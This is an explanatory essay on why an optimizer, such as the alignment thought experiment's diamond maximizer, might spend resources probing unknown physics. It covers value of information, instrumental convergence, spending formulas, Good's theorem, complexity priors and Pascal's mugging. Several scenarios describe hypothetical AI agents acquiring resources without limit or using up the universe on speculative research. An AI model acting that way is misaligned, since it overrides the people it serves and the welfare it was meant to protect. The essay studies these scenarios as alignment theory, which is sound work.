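# Why an optimizer might probe unknown physics for resources

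## The question and the background it needs

An optimizer is an agent that chooses actions by how well their outcomes score on some goal. Achieving most goals takes matter and energy, so the laws of physics limit how well an optimizer can do, and nobody knows all of those laws. Some optimizers may therefore have a reason to use some of their resources for physics experiments at extreme energies or densities, in case the results lead to more resources than the known universe can supply.

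Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible. It controls many galaxies and knows how to turn them into diamond, but it thinks there is a tiny chance that undiscovered physics would allow vastly more diamond than those galaxies could yield. The agent must decide whether to use some of its resources for experiments to look for that physics, how many experiments to run, and whether to run them before or after it starts making diamond.

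The agent's endowment is the resources it can reach if known physics is right and complete. New physics means laws or phenomena that current theories do not describe. A speculative payoff is resources or value available to the agent only if a particular piece of new physics is real. The pull of that payoff is the increase in expected value that the agent sees in investigating it.

### Expected value and the value of information

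A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. For the diamond agent the number could simply be the mass of diamond that ever exists. Credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. To get the expected value of an action $a$, multiply the utility of each possible outcome $o$ by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

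An expected-value maximizer picks the action for which this sum is highest.

The usual argument that a capable agent would maximize expected value rests on a theorem from economics. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less persuaded by arguments of this kind, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. So it seems safest to treat expected-value maximization as an assumption about the agent, and to remember that other decision rules exist. The theorem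 also doesn't specify the shape of the utility function, which could be bounded, meaning that it has a ceiling no outcome can exceed.

Experiments produce information, which has its own value. Suppose the agent can make 100 units of diamond by a method it knows. A second method would make 1,000 units if a certain hypothesis about physics is true, but would waste all the material if it is false. The agent thinks the hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true. The second method's expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so the agent should stick with the first.

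Suppose the agent can first run a perfectly reliable test of the hypothesis. With probability 5% the result is positive and the agent makes 1,000 units. With probability 95% it is negative and the agent falls back on its 100. The expected value of testing first is 50 + 95 = 145 units, which is 45 more than the agent could expect without the test. This difference is the value of the information, and the agent should run the test if doing so uses fewer than 45 units. If the credence were a hundred times smaller and the payoff a hundred times larger, the test would be worth slightly more, about 50 units, which is why the diamond agent's tiny chance is hard to dismiss.

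In the general definition, which Bostrom takes from formal decision models, the value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect when it decides optimally with the information and when it decides optimally without it. In these models information never has negative value, since the agent can always ignore it. It has zero value if no possible result would change what the agent does. For example, the test would be worthless if the second method could make at most 80 units, because the agent would use the first method whatever the test showed.

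The rule that information never hurts applies only to having the information, and getting it can do harm. A physics experiment uses up matter, and in the worst case it could wreck what the agent already has.

### The diamond maximizer

The diamond agent comes from a thought experiment in AI alignment. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the field, asks how to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The article uses diamond because its amount seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. This avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values to a machine. The article also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals.

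Even so, the definition depends on what a carbon atom is. We might define it as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, but protons consist of quarks, and there may be something beneath quarks. Arbital considers an agent whose hypotheses contain only classical atoms, roughly the physics of 1900. When this agent sees evidence of nuclei and quantum effects, none of its hypotheses can describe such a world directly. The simplest one that still fits is that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe that supposedly surrounds the computer. It isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have stopped caring about nearly all the diamond it could really reach.

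An agent with that fault might look, from outside, much like one that gambles on speculative physics, but it would be acting on a goal no longer tied to the real world, not on a calculation about payoffs. To keep the question about experiments separate from this fault, we have to assume that the agent can carry its goal over from an old theory to a new one. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem, with no candidate formula.

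The assumption doesn't remove all of the difficulty. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, counts as carbon. New physics could raise much harder questions of this kind. If an experiment opened up a region of space where particles had different masses, the region might contain nothing that the agent would count as diamond, and it would then have no value to the agent, however large it was.

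### Why resources and knowledge serve most goals

The puzzle does not depend on diamond in particular. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and the basic resources are space, time, free energy and matter. Bostrom generalizes the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as better technology, more resources and many kinds of information, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of agents will pursue them.

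Even an agent with a modest goal might have a use for extra resources. For example, one that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it has made 32, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about.

Bostrom's scenario also shows why new physics would matter to such an agent. Self-replicating probes spread from the home planet in a growing sphere, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter permanently out of reach. The endowment is therefore enormous but finite, and an agent whose utility keeps rising with resources cannot exceed that limit under known physics. Bostrom mentions in passing that a superintelligence might exploit "as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena", but the paper doesn't pursue the point.

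*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the claim about resources mathematically. Its model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities over the regions, and resources taken from one region allow actions in others. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get outside region $i$ without resources from $i$. Suppose that stripping region $i$ yields at least as many resources as it uses, and that the resources gained allow a strategy elsewhere with utility above $u$. Then an agent that is indifferent to region $i$ strips it under every optimal strategy. If the agent does care about the region, but its utility there varies by at most $\Delta u_i$, the same holds when the strategy elsewhere has utility above $u + \Delta u_i$.

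Their worked example is a toy universe of bits, in which the agent wants bits to be 1. It can burn an ordered bit (a 0 or a 1) to gain a unit of energy, but that bit is then permanently disordered. It can use a unit of energy to flip a bit somewhere else. If the agent is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros to flip in the others, it burns all the bits in the first region, or all but one.

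Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that these results are unsurprising, but their theorems have two limits that matter for the diamond agent. The agent in their model is more or less omniscient and knows the laws of physics, so it never has to wonder whether a resource exists. The theorems also concern actions that return at least the resources they use, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. An experiment in search of new physics will most likely return nothing. The general case for acquiring resources therefore explains why an agent would want a speculative resource if it were available, but doesn't establish that searching for one is worthwhile. That depends on how likely the agent thinks success is and what the search would require. Bostrom similarly allows that even an agent with no rivals may leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for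 it, because development would take too many resources, or because the result could threaten the agent's own stability.

### Where undiscovered physics could be

Physicists can say a fair amount about where new physics is not, because of how they build theories. An effective theory is accurate within a stated range of energies or distances and leaves out the details of whatever happens beyond it. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) remarks that nobody needs a theory of quarks, or of quantum gravity, to study water in everyday life. Physicists also don't need to know the deeper theory to write down the effective one.

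The cutoff is the energy above which an effective theory can no longer be trusted. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) describes it as a heavy mass scale, $\Lambda$, above which physicists expect to need a new description. Below the cutoff, unknown high-energy physics shows up only as slight corrections, which shrink as the ratio $E/\Lambda$ of the energy being studied to the cutoff gets smaller. Higher energies correspond to shorter distances because more energetic particles have shorter wavelengths and can probe finer detail.

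In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known, at one level of description. Following Frank Wilczek, he calls these laws the Core Theory, which consists of the Standard Model of particle physics plus general relativity where gravity is weak. The Core Theory is an effective quantum field theory, so it comes with its own range of validity, set mainly by the energy of each particle interaction. Newton's law of gravity has no such built-in range. It failed for strong gravity, but it could equally have failed for very weak gravity or for antimatter.

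Particle physicists measure those energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026) gives it as exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A TeV is a trillion electronvolts. The Planck energy, at the far end of the scale, is the energy around which quantum effects of gravity should become strong and present theories should break down. NIST, the US standards agency, puts it at 1.22 × 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, or about 10¹⁶ TeV. The other figures in the table are Carroll's.

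| Energy per particle or collision | In eV | In TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Generous ceiling for everyday life | 10⁹ | 0.001 |
| Safe cutoff for the Core Theory | 10¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Whole proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider | 10¹³ | 10 |
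| Planck energy | 1.22 × 10²⁸ | 1.22 × 10¹⁶ |

(The cutoff sits below the collider's headline energy because each proton's energy is shared among many constituents.)

The Planck energy is only about two billion joules, roughly what a full tank of petrol releases. The difficulty is getting all of it into a single particle, and the largest collider on Earth falls short by a factor of about a thousand trillion.

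On Carroll's account, something useful could still be hiding at ordinary energies in two ways, but both look nearly ruled out. First, the known fields might behave differently from what the Core Theory predicts, but the corrections should be tiny. As an illustration, a correction of order $(E/\Lambda)^2$ would be about one part in ten thousand at 10⁹ eV, the upper limit of everyday energies, and around one part in 10²¹ for chemistry. Second, there might be unknown particles or forces. But any particle that interacts noticeably with electrons should also appear when electrons and their antiparticles collide, and measurements at an earlier collider ruled out any unknown light particle that interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a human body in a lifetime, about one interacts with it. Any new long-range force must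 be weaker than gravity at distances beyond a tenth of a millimetre.

The remaining unknown physics is very energetic, very short-lived, very feeble or very rare, or occurs where gravity is too strong for the Core Theory, such as in black holes and the very early universe. Dark matter and dark energy, which have effects on the scale of galaxies and beyond, are also unexplained. So if large undiscovered resources exist, the plausible places to look are extremes of energy, density or distance. Carroll doesn't claim that his argument is a proof. It assumes, among other things, that forces act locally, so it might not rule out a force that depends on how the particles in an object are arranged. Carroll sees little motivation for that idea, but an agent might still give it some credence, particularly because low-energy searches take few resources.

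Carroll points out in the same paper that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. He expects that the particles still to be found will either need multi-billion-dollar accelerators to make them and then decay within zeptoseconds (a zeptosecond is 10⁻²¹ seconds), or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate them. A diamond agent that owned galaxies could afford the accelerators, but the short lifetimes and weak interactions might still be obstacles, since a larger budget would not change them. New physics very probably exists, and dark matter is the obvious sign of it, but the claim that anyone could use it to make diamond is much narrower and deserves a much lower credence.

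### What a judgement depends on

Whether the agent should build experiments, and how many, comes down to these quantities:

- The size of the payoff compared with the endowment. The proposals that come up most often are other vacuum states, baby universes and hypercomputers.
- The agent's credence that the physics behind the payoff is real.
- The chance that research succeeds if it is real. The agent could look at the wrong energy, or find the effect and have no way to exploit it.
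- The cost, in matter, energy and delay, which for this agent means diamonds it does not make.
- The danger that an experiment destroys some or all of the endowment.
- The decision rule. An expected-value maximizer with unbounded utility may pay heavily for a tiny chance that an agent with bounded utility, or one that dislikes relying on doubtful models, would turn down.

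## Calculating how strongly a possible payoff attracts an optimizer

In a ten-minute talk at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, Anna Salamon argued that a maximizer might stake everything on unknown physics. She credited most of the work to a co-author, Carl Shulman. MIRI, the AI safety institute where both worked (then called the Singularity Institute), later released a transcript.

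Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, describes agents whose utility is the number of copies of some particular genome, up to a limit of $n$ copies. Copies beyond the limit add nothing. Suppose such an agent can have either a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of the whole universe. Its choice depends on $n$:

- If $n$ is small, a trillionth of the universe is already enough to make $n$ copies, so the agent takes the certain option.
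- If $n$ is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the agent takes the 10% chance. The whole universe is worth a trillion times as much as a trillionth of it, so the gamble has a hundred billion times the expected value.
- If $n$ is far larger than the universe can hold, the agent also has to consider physics that might let it exceed that limit.

In Salamon's example of the third case, the agent assigns a credence of 10⁻²⁰ to strange physics that would let it make 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected number of copies is therefore 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁸⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a genome takes many atoms, so the agent can make fewer than 10⁸⁰ copies by ordinary means. The expected number from strange physics is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times larger, and Salamon concludes that the agent gambles everything on it. Salamon compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that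 even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life.

The argument applies only to agents whose utility has no ceiling or keeps rising far beyond what known physics can supply. If $n$ were a million times the universe's capacity, a credence of 10⁻²⁰ would give an expected gain of at most 10⁻¹⁴ of what the agent already has, and almost any experiment would use up more than that.

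A few-sentence story posted online applies the same reasoning to an agent with much better values. After several near-disasters, people build an AI whose goals are complicated and roughly utilitarian. It makes itself more intelligent, notices some oddities in physics, and judges that it has a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe. It then uses up the entire universe on physics research, presumably leaving nothing for the lives it was supposed to improve.

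Wei Dai's essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) makes a related proposal, but presents it as something people might want. If our universe is a simulation running inside a much richer one, a superintelligence descended from us might be able to influence the richer universe, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computer or appealing to the altruism of whoever runs it. Wei Dai suggests that the superintelligence use some fraction of this universe's resources to look for such opportunities and work out what to do about them. The search would be mostly reasoning and computation, without accelerators. Wei Dai worries that the search would get no empirical feedback on many philosophical questions, so a mistake anywhere in the reasoning could waste an enormous amount of value.

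The essay considers whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price. Wei Dai is unsure, but points out that the proposal is to get into a position to find out what to do, which is different from paying the mugger. The distinction is convincing as long as finding out uses few resources, but in the story the investigation uses up the universe.

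Human donors can face the same calculation. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines someone choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save a life by distributing bednets against malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and there is a tiny chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Donating to the research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive that the donor should therefore choose the research, but argues that the ways of avoiding this conclusion have worse implications.

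### How much to spend

To decide how many resources to put into research, the agent needs to estimate how its chance of success grows with the resources it uses. Knowing that the expected payoff is huge isn't enough to determine whether it should build one laboratory or convert every galaxy into laboratories.

As an illustration, suppose the endowment is worth $V_0$ if the agent uses all of it in the ordinary way, such as making diamond. The agent spends a fraction $x$ of the endowment on research, and its credence that the new physics is real is $p$. If the physics is real and the research succeeds, the agent gains $V_1$. Let the chance of success, if the physics is real, be $1 - e^{-kx}$, where $k$ measures how productive the research is. Spending $1/k$ of the endowment then gives a 63% chance of success, spending twice as much gives 86%, and spending five times as much gives 99.3%. The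 expected value of the plan is

$$EV(x) = (1-x)V_0 + p\left(1 - e^{-kx}\right)V_1$$

Each small increase in $x$ costs the agent $V_0$ per unit and brings in $pkV_1e^{-kx}$ per unit. The agent should keep increasing its spending until the two are equal, which happens at

$$x^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{pkV_1}{V_0}\right)$$

If this value is negative, the agent spends nothing, and if it is above 1, the agent spends everything. The model takes $p$ as given, although choosing it is hard, and ignores any danger from the experiments.

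If the credence is Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ and the payoff is worth 10³⁰ endowments, the expected payoff of guaranteed success, $pV_1$, is ten billion endowments. With $k = 100$, the agent spends $\ln(10^{12})/100$, which is about 28% of its endowment. With $k = 1{,}000$, it spends about 3%. The table shows the share for other payoffs at the same credence.

| Payoff, in endowments | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ | $k = 1{,}000$ |
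|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁰ | 23% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 10³⁰ | 100% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 10⁶⁰ | 100% | 97% | 9.9% |
| 10¹²⁰ | 100% | 100% | 24% |

The payoff appears inside a logarithm, so increasing it raises spending only slowly. At $k = 100$, a payoff ten times as large adds only 2.3 percentage points to the spending, because the agent soon runs out of things to find. By the time the agent stops in the 28% case, its research would have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing the new physics if it were real. The repeated failures have therefore reduced the agent's credence in the new physics from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻³².

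The bottom row is a cautious version of Salamon's example, since 10²⁰⁰ copies is more than 10¹²⁰ times what the endowment could supply. At $k = 100$ the formula gives 235%, so the agent spends everything, as in the story. At $k = 1{,}000$ it stops at 24% and uses the remaining three quarters of the universe in the ordinary way. So the story's ending doesn't follow just from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Research also has to be slow enough that the last galaxy still buys a useful improvement in the chance of success. (An agent that really spent everything would have nothing left with which to exploit its discovery, so it would presumably keep some reserve.)

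However, the moderate answers depend heavily on the exponential curve, in which each additional $1/k$ of spending cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same factor. If the chance of failure instead fell as $1/(1+kx)$, doubling the effort would only roughly halve it after the early stages. With a payoff of 10³⁰ endowments, the agent would then spend everything at both $k = 100$ and $k = 1{,}000$, and would keep something back only once $k$ reached about ten billion. Nobody knows which curve fits the search for unknown physics. A scan through a fixed range of energies eventually finishes, but an agent that can always think of another theory to test might face the slower curve. The story's ending looks about right for that agent.

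If the payoff is infinite, $k$ no longer matters, because any positive amount of research has infinite expected value. The agent therefore can't use expected value to decide how much research to do. Bostrom's *Infinite ethics* (2011) examines an extended decision rule under which the agent first maximizes the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, and considers finite values only to break ties. Each extra bit of spending slightly raises the chance of success, so an agent using this rule would spend its whole endowment on research, however productive the research was. Bostrom treats this willingness to sacrifice any finite value as a serious problem for the rule.

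A comment on the essay *On infinite ethics* describes a device that would fill the universe with joy but end scientific research. Someone determined to pursue infinite value would refuse to use it, because further research has a small chance of showing how to create infinite joy. The commenter thinks the same problem arises with a payoff of 10¹⁰⁰, which seems partly right. Suppose the payoff is 10¹⁰⁰ times what the device offers, the agent's credence in it is 10⁻²⁰, and $k = 1{,}000$. On the exponential curve, the agent would refuse the device at first, spend about 19% of its endowment on research, and then switch the device on, whereas with an infinite payoff it would never do so.

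### Whether another hour of physics is worth it

The post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes an agent that values the future 10% less with each year of delay. After 70 years, anything the agent does is worth about 0.1% of its original value. If the agent assigns a 0.1% probability to time travel being possible, then according to the post, its best plan from then on is to look for a way back to the past and do everything there.

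In the discussion below the post, one commenter said the expected value was so large that people should study physics around the clock. Another replied that even if a discovery would be worth more than anything else, the next hour of studying physics might not be. The expected value of that hour is the payoff multiplied by how much the hour raises the chance of discovery, or how much sooner it brings the discovery, not by the credence that time travel is possible for someone, eventually. Other activities might also do more than studying physics to bring the discovery closer.

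The spending formula already includes this correction, since it multiplies $p$ by the change in the chance of success. With a payoff of 10³⁰ endowments and $k = 100$, spending the first thousandth of the endowment gives a 9.5% chance of success if the physics is real. After accounting for $p$, the expected gain is nearly a billion endowments. Once the agent has spent 28%, spending another thousandth has an expected return of less than a thousandth. So the objection correctly explains why the agent stops, but it isn't a reason not to start. The first hour of research would only be not worthwhile if $k$ were below 10⁻¹⁰, which would mean that spending the entire universe on research gave less than a one in ten billion chance of success.

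The objection is more persuasive when applied to a human physicist today. If later generations will do all the worthwhile research anyway, an hour of work now mostly saves an hour of work later, so its value is roughly that of the saved hour, plus whatever is gained from having the answer sooner. An agent that controls all the resources has no one else to leave the research to, although it can still do it later.

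The commenter who raised the objection also recommended getting right the "meta-research question" of how best to make the discovery. The model can estimate how much this is worth. Raising $k$ from 100 to 1,000 cuts the agent's research spending from 28% of its endowment to 3%, so the agent would give up to about a quarter of its endowment for the improvement. Such an agent might spend a long time on theory, computers and instrument design before it ran any extreme experiments.

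Bostrom makes a similar point about infinite payoffs. The extended rule might make studying infinite possibilities a top priority, but people might not have to abandon everything else, because building a fairer, richer and better-educated society may be an efficient way to understand those possibilities. This makes the rule's practical implications much less strange for people. It is less reassuring for the diamond agent, because even indirect work toward that understanding would use resources that could have become diamond.

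### Gambling with a share of the universe

Salamon suggests that even an agent that stakes the universe on a credence of 10⁻²⁰ may be fairly risk-averse about resources, because its ability to do physics experiments is "not linear in the amount of universe you have access to". Half of the universe might be nearly as good for research as all of it.

In the same illustrative model, suppose the speculative payoff is so large that the agent cares only about its chance of getting it. If the agent controls a share $s$ of the universe and spends all of it on research, its chance of success is $1 - e^{-ks}$, given that the physics is real. The values of $p$ and $V_1$ are the same whichever share it gets, so they don't affect the comparison. With $k = 100$, a tenth of the universe gives a 99.995% chance of success, so the agent would take a guaranteed tenth over a 99% chance of everything. A diamond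 maker that values each galaxy equally and ignores new physics would prefer even a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed tenth.

The agent would not always be this cautious. At $k = 100$, a trillionth of the universe gives only about a one in ten billion chance of success, so the agent would still prefer Salamon's 10% chance of the whole universe. It would take the certain trillionth only if $k$ were above about a hundred billion. If the decisive experiment needed a single machine that used half the universe, a tenth of the universe would be useless for research, so the agent would gamble it for a chance at the whole. Salamon says only that the agent "may well" be risk-averse, which seems the right amount of confidence.

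The conference abstract, Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, makes the broader claim that very different utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. Agents hoping for vast payoffs from new physics might have seemed an obvious exception, but they fit the claim if large and small budgets buy similar chances of discovery. (The idea of risk aversion about resources has since become a training proposal, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026).)

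### Free information and Good's theorem

When research uses no resources, the agent doesn't need a spending formula, because free information never lowers a maximizer's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

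Write $e$ for the possible results of an experiment, $s$ for the possible states of the world and $a$ for the available actions. The theorem then says

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action before it sees any result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax system to maximize national income. If the government can choose a different system for each US state, it does at least as well as with one system for the whole country, because it could always choose the same system everywhere.

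The proof needs several conditions, and experiments in extreme physics may not meet some of them. One condition is that the information is free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so no accelerator meets this condition. The theorem guarantees that the term $p(1 - e^{-kx})V_1$ in the spending formula is never negative, but not that it exceeds the cost, $xV_0$.

The observation also must not change anything that the success of the agent's actions depends on. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it's dry, he says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. An experiment that could destroy part of the endowment also violates this condition.

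The agent must also expect to learn correctly from the result and then choose the best action. Skyrms describes a prisoner who can't expect to learn correctly, because a captor is about to insert a mindworm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A compulsive loser learns the right lesson but then picks the worst option. The diamond agent could have a similar problem if it can't carry its goal over to a new theory of physics. If a discovery might leave it pursuing something other than diamond, it could reasonably prefer not to make the discovery.

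*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions. The probabilities of the states must not depend on which action the agent takes, and the agent's prior probabilities must meet some technical requirements, such as adding up to one. The paper also cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that when someone gathers information, other people's reactions can leave everyone worse off, though an agent without rivals can ignore this problem. According to Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?*, agents with imprecise probabilities can't rely on the theorem either.

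Ahmed and Salow describe a less obvious failure caused by imprecise observation. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points to one of the numbers 0 to 59, and a glance narrows its position down to the true number and the two beside it. If the true number is odd, two of the three are even, so "even" looks more likely, and vice versa. Suppose a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Someone who doesn't look won't bet, but someone who looks will buy the losing bet every time. The example assumes that people can't tell exactly what evidence they have received, which philosophers dispute. An agent that knew how its detectors worked and recorded their readings could probably avoid the problem.

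Some ways of studying extreme physics come much closer to meeting the conditions than others. Analysing old data takes little effort and leaves the universe's resources unchanged. Observing collisions caused by cosmic rays (high-energy particles from space) is similar, because those collisions happen whether or not anyone builds a detector.

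## How much credence to give physics with enormous payoffs

The spending formula depends on the agent's credence $p$ that the new physics is real, and Salamon's 10⁻²⁰ was only an example. Nobody can estimate $p$ by counting past cases, since nobody has observed the new physics. The agent has to start from a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence. Depending on the prior, its incentive to investigate new physics can be overwhelming or almost zero.

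A common proposal for an ideal reasoner is the complexity prior. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that generates the world the hypothesis describes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so each program's share halves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) gives the example of a 20-bit hypothesis, which starts at one in 1,048,576. To raise it to about 50%, the agent needs evidence that is 1,048,576 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that strong is common. For example, anyone who watches 20 coin flips ends up believing in a sequence that had odds of about a million to one against it.

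The length that matters is the length of the program, which can be very different from the length in English. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that simulated the equations of electromagnetism.

By this standard, 10⁻²⁰ is a generous credence. It corresponds to new physics that takes only about 66 bits, or eight characters of text, to specify beyond the physics the agent already accepts. If the new physics took 83 characters to specify, its prior would be about 10⁻²⁰⁰, low enough to cancel Salamon's payoff of 10²⁰⁰ copies.

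### Payoffs that outgrow the penalty

Unfortunately, an enormous payoff can take few bits to describe. Suppose a mechanism takes 300 bits to state, and a whole number $n$ in the theory sets the payoff at $10^n$ endowments. The program has to include $n$, which a simple code encodes using two bits per binary digit.

| Payoff, in endowments | Total bits | Prior credence | Expected payoff, in endowments |
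|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 308 | 10⁻⁹³ | 10⁻⁸³ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 314 | 10⁻⁹⁵ | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 320 | 10⁻⁹⁶ | 10⁹⁰⁴ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 340 | 10⁻¹⁰² | 10⁹⁹⁹⁸⁹⁸ |

Between the second row and the third, the description grows by six bits, so the credence falls by a factor of 64. The payoff grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰⁰.

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", illustrates the point with a stranger who promises a vast reward for five dollars. If the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, a listener can reply that the full story, including the laws of the stranger's home universe and the stranger's reasons for making the offer, surely takes more than 332 bits to describe, which brings its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the stranger could instead offer to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) lives. To cancel that payoff, the story would need roughly a googol bits, which is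 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it clearly isn't that complicated.

An agent that adds up utility times probability over all hypotheses therefore keeps meeting larger terms, and the total never converges. Predictions don't have this problem because probability, unlike utility, is capped. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so each contributes at most its own small weight to the prediction.

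De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem is general. In the proof, the environment is an unknown function that turns each input from the agent into an output, and utility depends on the output. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and these probabilities stay above some positive lower limit that a program can calculate. The proof then goes as follows:

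1. List all possible programs. Let $B(j)$ be the largest output that any of the first $j$ programs gives for the new input, ignoring those that never finish. This sequence outgrows every computable function, in the sense that it exceeds any given one infinitely often.
2. For each of these record outputs, construct a hypothesis that matches all the past results but gives a utility of at least $B(j)$ on the new input.
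3. The reciprocals of these hypotheses' probabilities grow no faster than some computable function. So infinitely often, the utility is at least as large as one over the probability.
4. Each of those cases contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many of them, so the sum can't converge.

(The utilities could also be hugely negative, in which case the terms have an absolute value of at least 1.) So a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the second step works for any finite set of past results.

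*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. De Blanc questions the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The diamond agent cares about diamonds, not its detector's readings, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the table above doesn't depend on perceptions, so the same problem should arise when utility depends on diamonds themselves.

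For an agent with unbounded utility, then, the complexity prior leaves the expected value of every option undefined, including just making diamond, rather than making new physics infinitely attractive. Hoping that good and bad possibilities cancel out doesn't solve this. An experiment might destroy a googolplex diamonds instead of creating them, but as Yudkowsky points out in a similar case, nothing forces the two probabilities to match exactly, and the huge stakes would magnify any difference.

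### The leverage penalty

Another approach is to lower the credence in proportion to the payoff. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being in a position to affect $N$ others should fall by a factor of about $N$, which Yudkowsky calls the leverage penalty. The reason is that if $N$ people exist, very few of them can each control what happens to all the rest. Suppose that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any event, and that at most ten events settle how someone's life goes. A randomly chosen person then has at most a $100/N$ chance of being responsible for the fate of $N$ people. Multiplying by $N$ gives an expected impact of at most 100 people, however large $N$ is. The same counting works for points in a network of causes and effects, so it could also apply to an agent that cares about diamonds.

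The penalty also violates de Blanc's assumption that the probabilities have a computable lower limit. No program can calculate in advance how large the payoffs of all other programs will be, so probabilities that shrink as payoffs grow have no such limit.

The penalty still allows belief in ordinary large stakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future containing 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, and overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence. Human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, so a look around the room provides enough evidence if few other beings ever have experiences like those of people on Earth.

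The penalty causes trouble when the payoff is much larger. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a physicist's colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. If the equations are true, future people could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent that future, for example by destroying civilization in a war, so they would be able to affect a googolplex lives. The penalty gives that a prior probability of about one in a googolplex. Overcoming it would take about a googol bits of evidence, which is more than any human could ever take in. It would always be more likely that the physicist's neurons had rearranged by chance and produced false evidence, so the physicist concludes that the equations must be wrong.

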